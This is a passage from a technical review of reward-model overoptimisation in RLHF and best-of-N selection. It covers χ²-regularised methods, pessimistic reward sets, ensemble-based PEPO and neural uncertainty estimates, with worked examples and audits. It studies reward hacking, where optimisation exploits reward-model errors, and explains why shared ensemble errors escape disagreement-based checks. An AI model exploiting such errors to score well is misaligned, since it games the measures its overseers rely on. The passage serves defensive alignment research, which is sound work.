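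The Cauchy–Schwarz bound implies that a χ² limit prevents this failure when the mean squared error is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, the average ratio is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000. If the mean squared error is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

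It is also unclear whether the heavy-tailed failure affects present reward models. It cannot occur if the reward is bounded or light-tailed, and training may not find the policies in the construction. The scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave a chatbot's responses looked roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them for 1 per cent of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. These tests measure the tail of the score, so they suggest but don't establish that the error is also light-tailed. The paper concludes that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

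### Regularising with χ²

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the KL penalty with one based on χ². The core of their argument is short. Let p̂ maximise E_p[r̂] − (α/2)·A_p. Since p̂ does at least as well on this objective as any comparator π, its shortfall in true reward is at most

[ε√A_π + (α/2)·A_π] + [ε√A_p̂ − (α/2)·A_p̂].

The second bracket is at most ε²/(2α), however far the optimised policy drifts, because the penalty grows in proportion to A_p̂ while the error bound grows only with √A_p̂. Setting α = ε/√A_π bounds the whole expression by 2√(A_π·ε²), which depends on the comparator's coverage but not on the optimised policy's. A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way, because the KL divergence can stay small while A_p̂ is very large.

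The best α depends on A_π, which nobody knows in advance. With ε = 0.01 and A_π = 25, the best α gives a guarantee of 0.1. Setting α = ε doesn't require knowing anything about the comparator and gives 0.18. The gap widens for comparators that are less well covered.

Their practical algorithm, χPO, modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, a reward equals α·log z plus a constant for each prompt, where z = π/π_ref is the density ratio between the optimal policy π for that reward and the reference policy π_ref. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fits the policy directly. χPO replaces log z with z + log z. The χ² penalty adds the z term, and the logarithm remains because expressing the reward through the policy requires every response to keep a positive probability.

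For n comparisons and a suitable α, the theorem bounds the shortfall against a comparator π, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√(A_π·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

R is the range of the true reward, V bounds the reward differences that the policies imply, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, responses sampled from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the optimum for the regularised true reward, which is another form of realisability. The factor e^(2R), like the constant κ earlier, arises because lopsided comparisons give little information about the rewards.

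The paper compares the penalties on an example with four responses. For n = 1,000, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time, and a poor one, worth 0, nearly all the rest. Two exotic responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. About 14 per cent of datasets contain neither, and the fitted reward may then swap their values. When it does, a policy trained with a KL penalty of α = 0.05 gives the worthless exotic response 96 per cent of the time. Even with the best possible α, about 0.15, the policy earns 0.03 less on average than always giving the safe response. A χ² penalty with α = 0.25 reduces this shortfall to 0.001.

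In one experiment, 1-billion-parameter models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared their summaries with a baseline. At a standard setting, χPO won 56.5 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 per cent, a difference within the noise. With a penalty one-tenth as strong and four passes over the data, χPO won 51.6 per cent and DPO won 0.5 per cent. These results support the claim that χ² regularisation resists overoptimisation, but they show little advantage over a well-tuned DPO.

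### Regularised selection instead of best-of-N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the same penalty when choosing among sampled responses, without training the policy. They assume a reward model with root-mean-square error ε under the base policy. They show that for every algorithm and every coverage level A of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a problem on which the algorithm falls short of a comparator with average ratio at most A by at least ¼√(Aε²). The χ² guarantee of 2√(Aε²) is therefore within a factor of 8 of the best possible.

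Best-of-N does worse. Apart from constants and logarithms, its shortfall is at most

A_π/N + √(N·ε²)

for rewards between 0 and 1. The first term is the risk of drawing too few good responses, and the second is the cost of selecting on errors. The best N balances them and gives a bound of order (A_π·ε²)^(1/3). With A_π = 25 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.14, whereas √(A_π·ε²) is 0.05. The authors construct problems on which no choice of N avoids the slower rate. If the comparator's maximum ratio is also small, however, best-of-N with a well-chosen N attains the faster one.

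Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the χ²-regularised optimum,

p̂(x) = p_pre(x)·max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/α).

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/α) over these responses is 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of N draws, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight max(0, (r̂ − λ)/α), and return the first one accepted.

The new method needs about 1/α draws, up to a logarithmic factor, because it makes no response much more than 1/α times as likely as before. The KL-regularised optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of order exp(1/α), so sampling from it the same way at α = 0.05 could take hundreds of millions of draws instead of dozens. For a fixed α, drawing more responses never pushes the new method below its guarantee, whereas best-of-N can fail once N is large.

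On grade-school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 reduced the accuracy of the small language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6 per cent, while the regularised method with its best α raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the regularised method by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The paper suggests that right-or-wrong rewards may favour best-of-N, because the optimal policy's average and maximum ratios are then equal.

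### The worst reward that fits the data

Pessimism can also work with a whole set of reward functions. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep every function in a class whose likelihood on the comparisons is close to the maximum. As Zhu and colleagues do for linear rewards, they then choose the policy whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable function in the set. Suppose the set contains the true reward r. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the comparator's worst-case value, so

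shortfall ≤ max over f in the set of E_π[r − f].

The comparator π is the only policy on the right-hand side, so the optimised policy needs no separate limit on its drift. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the right-hand side is at most √(A_π·ε²), where ε² is now the largest mean squared difference over the data between r and any f in the set.

Such a set must be valid, but it need not yield a number for each input. As with linear rewards, errors on different responses can then cancel. Suppose two reward functions remain:

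| Response | First function | Second function | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An optimiser that uses the lower bounds chooses C and gets 0.45. A policy that gives A and B equally often gets 0.5 under either function, so it ranks above C in worst-case evaluation.

Pace and colleagues' guarantee assumes realisability and bounded rewards. The part of the shortfall due to reward error shrinks as 1/√n, with factors that depend on the size of the function class, how flat the Bradley–Terry curve is and how well the data cover the optimal policy. Learning a model of the environment adds a second error. With neural networks, finding the worst function in the set is as hard as it was for the earlier general-class bound. The algorithm Pace and colleagues write out avoids this nested search by subtracting, for each trajectory,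 the largest disagreement between any two functions in the set, so it again relies on an uncertainty estimate for each input.

### An ensemble trained directly on preferences

χPO's theorem requires the responses in the data to come from the reference policy. Developers often break this condition by training on comparisons between other companies' models, whose output probabilities they can't see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove it with an algorithm called PEPO.

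PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. The training objective is slightly pessimistic because it adds 2 to the number of comparisons between two responses. If a response won 3 of 4 comparisons with another, its fitted probability of winning is 3/6 instead of 3/4. Each policy implies a reward for every response, and PEPO puts these L rewards on a common scale and takes the lowest. It then samples from the KL-regularised optimum for that lowest reward by drawing responses from one policy and rejecting those to which the others assign low probability.

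The theorem covers the tabular case, which has finitely many prompts and responses and treats each response separately. With 𝒳 prompts, 𝒜 responses, N comparisons and L = (7/2)·log(𝒳𝒜²/δ) members, rounded up, the shortfall in KL-regularised reward against any comparator π is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

√(A_π·e^R·𝒳𝒜²·log(1/δ)/N),

up to logarithmic factors and powers of R. When the KL penalty is strong, a second bound that shrinks as 1/N can be smaller, but it uses the comparator's maximum ratio. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices and rewards between 0 and R. Neither the data distribution nor A_π has to be known.

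The proof does establish something close to the lower of the two bounds an uncertainty oracle gives. With enough ensemble members, at least one is likely to underestimate any given response, so the minimum over members gives a lower bound on every response's reward relative to the average response in the data. Underestimates matter only through their mean square, which is where the proof uses the comparator's coverage. Adding members makes the lower bound more likely to hold but leaves less data for each, so the authors recommend the smallest number of members, L, that secures the bound.

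For 100 prompts with four possible responses each and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 37 members. For one prompt and the 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, it gives about 770, and the bound is vacuous for any feasible number of comparisons. The experiments used two or three members for the main models and a token-by-token approximation to the sampling rule. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with each method at its best epoch, PEPO beat the initial model in 76.1 per cent of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2 per cent for Mistral-7B. The corresponding figures for χPO were 70.7 and 82.8 per cent. These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them. The paper lists an extension beyond the tabular case as the main open problem.

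### The cost in extrapolation

All these methods assume some form of coverage instead of bounding the error at every input, and a density ratio measures coverage crudely. A policy that produces the unrated double mutant has an infinite density ratio, so the average-error bound gives no guarantee for it, even though the linear oracle bounded the error there by 0.20 once each single mutant had 100 ratings. A tabular ensemble also cannot transfer information from the single mutants to the double mutant, while worst-case evaluation over a set of linear rewards can do so only if the true reward is linear.

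Like any divergence budget, a χ² penalty does not account for where the reward model is reliable, so two responses with the same score get the same density ratio. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that such methods are too conservative in practice because they reject better responses that are only slightly out of distribution. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper on regularised selection.

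The limits in the earlier table also apply to a region of excellent outputs. If one reference output in 10,000 is excellent, a policy with an average ratio of at most 25 can produce such outputs less than 5 per cent of the time, however accurate the reward model is on them. With an oracle that was valid and sharp in that region, the policy could produce only excellent outputs.

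## Neural-network uncertainty estimates and how well they track reward error

Most uncertainty estimates used with neural reward models are related to the elliptical bound. Each assigns a number u(x) to every output x, and the optimiser subtracts βu(x) from the score, with β set by hand or tuned on held-out data. If the reward is linear in known features, theory gives a β for which βu(x) is an uncertainty oracle. Every common estimate for neural networks violates at least one condition of that theory, so its use has to be justified by measuring how well u(x) tracks the reward error.

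### Ensembles and bootstraps

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Its score is the average of the members' scores, and u(x) is their standard deviation. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member also trains on its own random resample of the data. Training many full copies of a language model takes a lot of compute, so the members often share most of one copy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates for reward models, includes two ensembles of this kind. One has 20 small networks, called heads, on top of a single frozen language model. The other has 8 low-rank adapters, which are sets of small trainable matrices that adjust the language model's layers.

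The theory behind u(x) is Bayesian. Suppose the reward is linear, θᵀφ(x), with normal rating noise of standard deviation σ and a normal prior of standard deviation s on each coefficient. Draw each member's starting coefficients θ₀ from the prior, add fresh noise ξᵢ to every rating, and choose the θ that minimises

[sum over ratings of (θᵀφ(xᵢ) − yᵢ − ξᵢ)²] + (σ²/s²)·‖θ − θ₀‖².

The members' coefficients then vary around the ridge estimate with covariance σ²V⁻¹, exactly the posterior covariance, where V = Σ + (σ²/s²)I. With many members, u(x) therefore approaches σ√(φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x)), the elliptical bound with σ in place of its multiplier. Resampling the data is a rough substitute for the added noise. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that the posterior standard deviation has the elliptical form in the linear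 case, and they treat the disagreement of a bootstrap ensemble as an estimate of it.

The penalty on moving away from θ₀ is essential. If the fit instead shrinks every member towards zero, a feature absent from the data gets a coefficient of zero in all of them, so that feature adds no disagreement between their predictions, however the data is resampled. *RewardUQ* penalizes each head for moving away from its random start, but the hyperparameter search set the penalty's weight to zero for two of the ten base models. Bai and colleagues test a variant that adds a fixed random network to each member for a similar purpose.

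With comparison data, u(x) also picks up differences between the members' arbitrary additive constants. To limit these, *RewardUQ* penalises scores far from zero.

No theorem shows that the trained members of a neural-network ensemble behave like draws from a posterior, or that random starting weights amount to a sensible prior over human preferences. Members built on the same pretrained language model also share much of its representation of text, so they can all fail to detect the same property of an answer.

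### Last-layer bounds and Laplace approximations

Another approach takes the activations z in a network's last hidden layer as the features and applies the elliptical formula to them. The usual derivation is a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. For a linear head trained on comparisons, the inverse covariance is

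H = [sum over comparisons of w·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ] + λI,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response. The weight w is P(1 − P), with P the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The uncertainty is u(x) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out w, so updating H takes less computation. Since w is at most a quarter, omitting it at least halves u(x) in directions where data are plentiful. If every comparison had a predicted reward gap of 5, u(x) would shrink about twelvefold there. A larger β can undo the reduction only if it is the same in all directions. The framework sets β to 0.5 for this method, far below the 65 or so needed to cover all feature vectors at once with 4,096 features.

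When the whole network trains on the comparisons, its features depend on the labels, so the elliptical theorem no longer applies. Adjusting the constant in the bound may not be enough to fix this. Suppose raters preferred confident answers, and after training the network represents all confident answers in nearly the same way. A confident but false answer on a topic nobody rated would then have features similar to those of rated answers, and u(x) would be low.

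Freezing a pretrained language model makes the features independent of the labels again, but the true reward then has to be linear in features that were trained to predict text. Starting from a network trained as a reward model makes linearity more plausible. However, u(x) then doesn't include uncertainty about the features that the network learned from the earlier comparisons.

One can also apply the Laplace approximation to more of the weights. *RewardUQ* lists *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) as applying it to a low-rank adapter, and that paper aims for an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data. Classical theory justifies the approximation for a well-specified model with a fixed number of identifiable parameters, as the amount of data grows without limit. But a network with more trainable weights than comparisons usually has many weight settings that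 fit the data equally well, and the approximation describes only the region around one of them.

### Dropout and random networks

Dropout applies a random mask that switches off some of a network's features. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that leaving dropout on after training gives approximate draws from a posterior, so u(x) can be the standard deviation of the scores across many masks. *RewardUQ* applies 20 masks just before the final layer of a language model trained with DPO and calculates the reward implied by each resulting policy.

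A linear head with coefficients θⱼ and features zⱼ shows the difficulty. If dropout removes each feature with probability p and scales up the rest to keep the mean unchanged, the variance of the score is

(p/(1 − p))·(θ₁²z₁² + … + θ_d²z_d²).

The formula for u(x) does not include the number of ratings, so once the coefficients have settled, a hundred times more data would not change it. A feature with a coefficient of zero adds nothing to u(x), whether a thousand ratings established that the coefficient is zero or there was no evidence about it. Interpreting u(x) as Bayesian uncertainty would require p to adapt to the data and the dropout distribution to be close to the true posterior, and a fixed p guarantees neither.

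Prediction error against a random network gives an uncertainty estimate without using ratings. Engineers fix a network with random weights, train a second network to imitate it on the dataset's inputs, and use the difference between their outputs at x as u(x). In the linear case, suppose the random coefficients are drawn from the prior and the imitator is trained on outputs with noise σ, using the same ridge penalty as before. The squared difference, averaged over many random networks, is then σ²φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x), the square of the elliptical estimate. For neural networks, the estimate detects reward errors only if the imitator fails wherever the reward model fails. The imitator may learn the random function well in a region where human preferences change unexpectedly, and u(x) will then be small there even if the reward model is wrong.

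The laboratory's 104 protein ratings allow a direct comparison, since none includes the third mutation, with its true coefficient of −0.8. For s = 1 and p = 0.1, these are the values of u(x), before any multiplier, for linear reward models:

| Estimate | First mutation only | First and third mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, all members shrunk towards zero | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble held near random starts | 0.01 | 1.00 |
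| Last-layer formula | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Last-layer formula, no feature for the third mutation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dropout | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Error against random networks | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Typical actual error | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The three estimates of 1.00 simply equal the prior standard deviation s, and they cover the error only because s exceeds 0.8.

### The condition in Pessimistic Bootstrapping

Bai and colleagues tried to control how an ensemble behaves away from its data. Their algorithm trains several Q-functions, which estimate the total future reward of an action, and penalises their disagreement. Applying the penalty only to recorded data left the Q-functions poorly behaved elsewhere, and shrinking the network weights did not fix this. The algorithm therefore adds artificial training points, which pair recorded states with actions from the current policy and need artificial targets.

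In the linear case, the feature matrix of these points replaces the ridge term λI in V. The theorem assumes that the points cover every direction of feature space by at least λ and that each target equals the true expected reward plus the value of what follows. Then β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) is a valid ξ-uncertainty quantifier as Jin and colleagues define it, with β of order T√d·log(T/ξ) for episodes of T steps and d features. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such targets are impossible to obtain in practice because they require knowledge of unobserved transitions, so the algorithm uses the ensemble's own estimate minus a penalty.

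In a one-step problem, such as scoring a chatbot's response, the correct target is the true reward. Using this theorem to make disagreement valid on unrated responses would therefore require knowing their true rewards beforehand. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the ordinary linear bound avoids it by assuming a limit on the size of the coefficients.

Still, wrong targets can lower the uncertainty estimate without reducing the error. Suppose the laboratory adds 100 artificial ratings of the third mutation, all equal to the current prediction of zero. For a design with that mutation alone, u(x) falls from 1.00 to 0.01, while the error stays at 0.8. With correct targets of −0.8, the same points would have removed the error too.

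Bai and colleagues also measured the disagreement during training on a simulated walking task. It was lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher for recorded actions with slight noise added, and high for random actions. This is evidence that disagreement rises with unfamiliarity, but they did not compare the disagreement with the error of the Q-functions.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can measure only the errors on which its members differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August preprint, make this precise. Suppose m reward models score responses to one prompt on a common scale, and write the score of member j as

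r̂ⱼ(x) = r(x) + bⱼ + eⱼ(x),

where bⱼ is a constant for the prompt and the error eⱼ averages zero over the candidate responses. Let each error have variance v, and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. If the constants bⱼ are equal, then

variance of the mean score's error = v·(1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m),

expected disagreement = v·(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The two quantities add up to v, so whatever part of one member's error variance does not show up as disagreement remains in the mean. For ten members:

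| Error correlation ρ | Error variance left in the mean | Expected disagreement | Typical error of the mean ÷ typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of v | 90% of v | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 55% of v | 45% of v | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 91% of v | 9% of v | 3.2 |

The last column compares standard deviations. A β that is right for independent errors is almost ten times too small at a correlation of 0.9. Disagreement can also overstate the mean's error, since it is highest when the errors are independent and the mean is most accurate.

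If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten members reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.1 independent members would. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than normal ones, the mean score overstates the reward of the best-of-N choice by at most √(2·log N) standard deviations of the mean's error, apart from the prompt constant. For N = 1,000, that limit is 3.7√v with one member and 3.5√v with ten, where v is the error variance of a single member. The limit also holds when a search procedure chooses candidates in response to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred and light-tailed given all earlier candidates and scores. Training a policy against the ensemble can break that condition.

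Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be estimated from the scores alone without further assumptions. Suppose h(x) is any function that averages zero over the candidates. Replacing the true reward r with r + h and every error eⱼ with eⱼ − h leaves all the scores, and therefore every measure of disagreement, unchanged, but it subtracts h from the error of the mean. More scoring cannot distinguish the two cases, because the scores are identical at every input. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence about r or an assumption about its structure.

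Shared errors have many possible sources, including biased annotators, missing features and a common pretrained model. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (2023) shows that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can score a policy's outputs very differently, and that the random seed used in pretraining strongly influences the policies trained on those scores. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately may therefore reveal errors that other ensembles miss. But models with different origins can still make correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab cite an analysis of nine language-model judges from seven model families, which found that the judges amounted to only about two independent votes.

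### What researchers have measured

An uncertainty estimate may rank errors correctly, be calibrated on average, or bound every error. Ranking is enough for choosing which outputs to label next, and average calibration is enough for forecasts about a fixed population. A pessimistic optimiser needs a bound that holds for every output it might select. Most measurements assess ranking or average calibration.

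In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned every member of an ensemble from the same small language model, giving each a new random final layer and a random half of a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. The main model had 417 million parameters. The ensemble's average preference probabilities were well calibrated, even when it was trained on Reddit data and tested on news articles.

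To test how well disagreement ranked the errors, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated it as the truth. It labelled the data for the ensembles, and they measured each ensemble's error as the distance between its predicted preferences and those of the reward model. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. It rose modestly with more members and larger models, while bootstrapping made no significant difference. When they used disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. The models are very small by current standards, so the 0.36 may not apply to today's models, but the results show that an ensemble can be well calibrated on average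 and still rank its errors poorly.

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four of the methods described above: the ensemble of heads, the ensemble of adapters, dropout and the last-layer formula. Its base models are generic Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It tests the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they need. The training sets are UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, a Skywork set with 77,000 and a Tulu 3 set with 273,000. All the final tests use RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

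The framework gives each response the interval r̂(x) ± βu(x) and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If a confident prediction is wrong and the label reflects the true rewards, at least one of the intervals must miss the true reward, even if the same constant is added to both rewards for the prompt. Confident wrong predictions therefore give a lower bound on how often intervals fail. Intervals can also fail when the predicted ranking is correct, because a response's reward can be greatly overestimated even when that response is the better one.

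To compare methods, *RewardUQ* uses a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

C_true/(A + 0.2(1 − A)) − C_false/((1 − A) + 0.2A).

Here A is the accuracy, and C_true and C_false are the shares of all comparisons that are confidently right and confidently wrong. If the accuracy is 90 per cent, and 60 per cent of comparisons are confidently right and 2 per cent confidently wrong, the score is 0.58.

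The last-layer formula did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when the training set was UltraFeedback. Initialisation mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a generic model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, whose training also changes the features. This fits the theory, since a linear head needs features in which the reward is nearly linear. The Skywork models had also seen far more preference data, so some of the gain comes from better reward scores rather than better uncertainty estimates. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

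A separate metric tests whether the bounds hold on average. The largest plausible reward gap between two responses gives an upper bound on the probability that raters prefer one of them. The framework groups comparisons with similar upper bounds and measures how far the share of comparisons in which raters preferred that response exceeds the group's average bound. This error was below 0.01 for every method on the two models examined in detail, and typically below 0.04 across all settings, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

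These low values are weak evidence that individual bounds hold. Suppose 100 comparisons each have an upper bound of 0.8, and the true preference probability is 0.7 for 80 of them and 0.99 for the other 20. The average is 0.76, so the metric records no error even though a fifth of the bounds are wrong. Preference probabilities near 1 also hide large reward errors. Overstating a reward gap of 5 as 7 changes the predicted probability only from 0.993 to 0.999, yet an optimiser would gain two units of score. RewardBench consists of fixed responses, and the paper deliberately leaves out optimisation to study the estimates in isolation.

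The audits by Afrin and Shihab come closer to optimisation because they select among sampled candidates. One audit uses five reward models from three families, with a sixth from a different family standing in for the true reward. Two small language models each generated up to 32 candidates per prompt. Going from one reward model to a panel of four cut the variance of the mean's error by a little under 40 per cent. Independent errors of equal size would have cut it by 75 per cent, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. The overestimate of the selected response's reward fell by 33 and 46 per cent for the two generators, but the response's shortfall against the best candidate fell by only 10 and 16 per cent. Afrin and Shihab treat these comparisons as descriptive because they ran only one panel of four and lacked paired records.

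Another audit uses grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. It covered 120 test problems with 32 candidate answers each. The candidate with the highest average score from five reward models was correct 10.0 per cent of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than with a typical single model. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the models' disagreement raised this to 10.8 per cent, a difference well within the noise. A perfect selector would have reached about 37 per cent, so neither rule achieved most of the available gain. The generator solved only 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, so the audit could have missed a moderate benefit from the penalty.

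### What a test could certify

A direct test of validity is simple to describe. Fix the reward model and βu(x), draw outputs independently from one distribution, observe the true reward of each, and count how often the error exceeds βu(x). If the violation rate were 1 per cent or more, the probability of seeing no violation in 299 draws would be at most

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

If 299 draws contain no violation, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 per cent. If one violation occurs, the same conclusion takes 473 draws. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 draws without a violation, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. No finite sample can show that the rate is zero, which uniform validity would require.

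The certificate applies only to the distribution from which the outputs were sampled. Even if the violation rate there is 1 per cent, best-of-100 could select a violation 63 per cent of the time. Developers can instead sample from the optimised policy, for instance by running best-of-100 on 299 random prompts and rating the selected outputs. As with a conformal guarantee for the optimised policy, a violation rate below 1 per cent would then weaken the regret bound by less than 0.01 for scores and rewards between 0 and 1. The limit on underestimates at the comparator would need its own test. If developers respond to a failed test by raising β or retraining the policy, they need a fresh sample afterwards.

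The test also requires the true reward. An exact checker can provide it for a mathematics problem, but only ratings are available for the helpfulness of an answer. A noisy rating can make a valid bound look violated, or hide a violation by erring in the same direction as the reward model.

### Noisy judges and two anchors

Researchers often use an anchor, such as a stronger reward model or a language-model judge, as a stand-in for the true reward r. If the anchor's score is r + η, every ensemble member appears to have an additional error of −η. Afrin and Shihab show that if η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², the measured error variance of the ensemble mean is too high by exactly τ². Disagreement between members is unaffected, so noise in the anchor looks like an error that all members share. The estimate of 1.5 effective members may therefore be too low.

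Their correction uses two anchors with independent errors η₁ and η₂. Let e be the error of the ensemble mean. Multiplying the two measured errors gives

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the errors are centred and uncorrelated, the last three terms average to zero, leaving the variance of e. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimates using one anchor were 0.87, 1.12 and 1.63 when its noise variance was 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With two anchors, the estimate was 0.62 at all three noise levels.

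The correction depends on the errors being uncorrelated, but the errors of learned judges may well be correlated. If the ensemble and both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount, that error cancels in each bracket and the audit measures it as zero. If only the anchors share a bias, the product includes its variance and the audit overestimates the ensemble's error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a learned judge.

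The paper's own check of two learned judges from different families shows how uncertain such anchors are. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, one judge measured a shortfall of 4.0 for the selected response and the other measured 7.3. Only the simulation has confirmed the two-anchor formula.

A variance still has to become a bound on individual errors. Afrin and Shihab derive one for scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the search, and if v̄ is a valid upper limit on the error variance, the error of the selected response, measured from its average for the prompt, is at most

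√(2v̄·log(N/δ)) + (2/3)·log(N/δ).

On the mathematics problems, 80 pairs of responses gave a typical variance estimate of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The resulting bound was no better than the trivial one in any of the 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates. According to the paper's calculation, about 100,000 pairs would bring the allowance down to the size of the estimate. That would still not be enough for 32 candidates and δ = 0.025, because the second term alone is 4.8 and the error can never exceed 2.

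## Experiments that optimise against penalised rewards

Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from a reward model's score often yields a policy with a higher true reward. A valid bound on the reward error would explain this, but so would an estimate that only roughly ranks outputs by risk, or a penalty that only keeps the policy close to its starting point. The experiments differ in how well they separate these explanations.

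### Uncertainty as a bonus in SEIKO

SEIKO collects new ratings as it trains and adds ĝ to the score, so its experiments test exploration and give only indirect evidence about penalties. Uehara and colleagues used it to fine-tune one diffusion model to design fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids, with four rounds of 500 ratings, and another to design drug-like molecules, with four rounds of 2,500 ratings. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to generate attractive pictures of animals, with about 15,000 ratings in all. Learned predictors stood in for the true reward. The image predictor, for example, had been trained on more than 400,000 human ratings from 1 to 10.

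| Method | Protein fluorescence | Drug-likeness | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, several rounds | 3.62 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| One round, no bonus | 3.66 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| SEIKO, elliptical bonus | 3.84 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

Both versions of SEIKO beat the greedy method on every problem, but the greedy method lacks both SEIKO's uncertainty bonus and the KL penalty that keeps each round's model close to the previous one. The one-round method in the second row rates only the pretrained model's outputs and then optimises once, yet it does better than the greedy method, which can direct its ratings towards promising designs. Something in the greedy method's repeated updates therefore does harm, possibly the missing KL penalty. A run with that penalty but no bonus would show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes.

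The bonuses were also much smaller than the linear theory requires. For images, the elliptical bonus had a multiplier of 0.01 and a ridge parameter λ of 0.001. If the norm of the true coefficients is bounded by S = 1, the theory requires a multiplier of at least √λ·S ≈ 0.032, before any allowance for noise. A bonus this small can still guide exploration well, because new ratings correct its errors.

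### BRAID on DNA, RNA and images

BRAID has no such correction. In a June 2024 preprint, Uehara and colleagues tested it on about 700,000 DNA enhancers (sequences that regulate gene activity) and about 300,000 short RNA sequences that affect how much protein a cell makes. They split each dataset at random and used one part to train a large network that stood in for the true reward. They removed the best sequences from the other part, keeping those below the 95th percentile for DNA and the 60th for RNA, and fitted the reward model to the rest. The optimiser therefore had to extrapolate to find anything better than the held-out top sequences.

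Uehara and colleagues compared two penalties with an unpenalised baseline. The elliptical penalty used the reward model's last layer as its features. The bootstrap version trained three heads on resampled data and optimised the lowest of their scores. All three methods had the same KL coefficient, which makes this a cleaner comparison than SEIKO's. Both penalised versions achieved higher rewards than the baseline on DNA and RNA, although the results are presented as plots without exact values.

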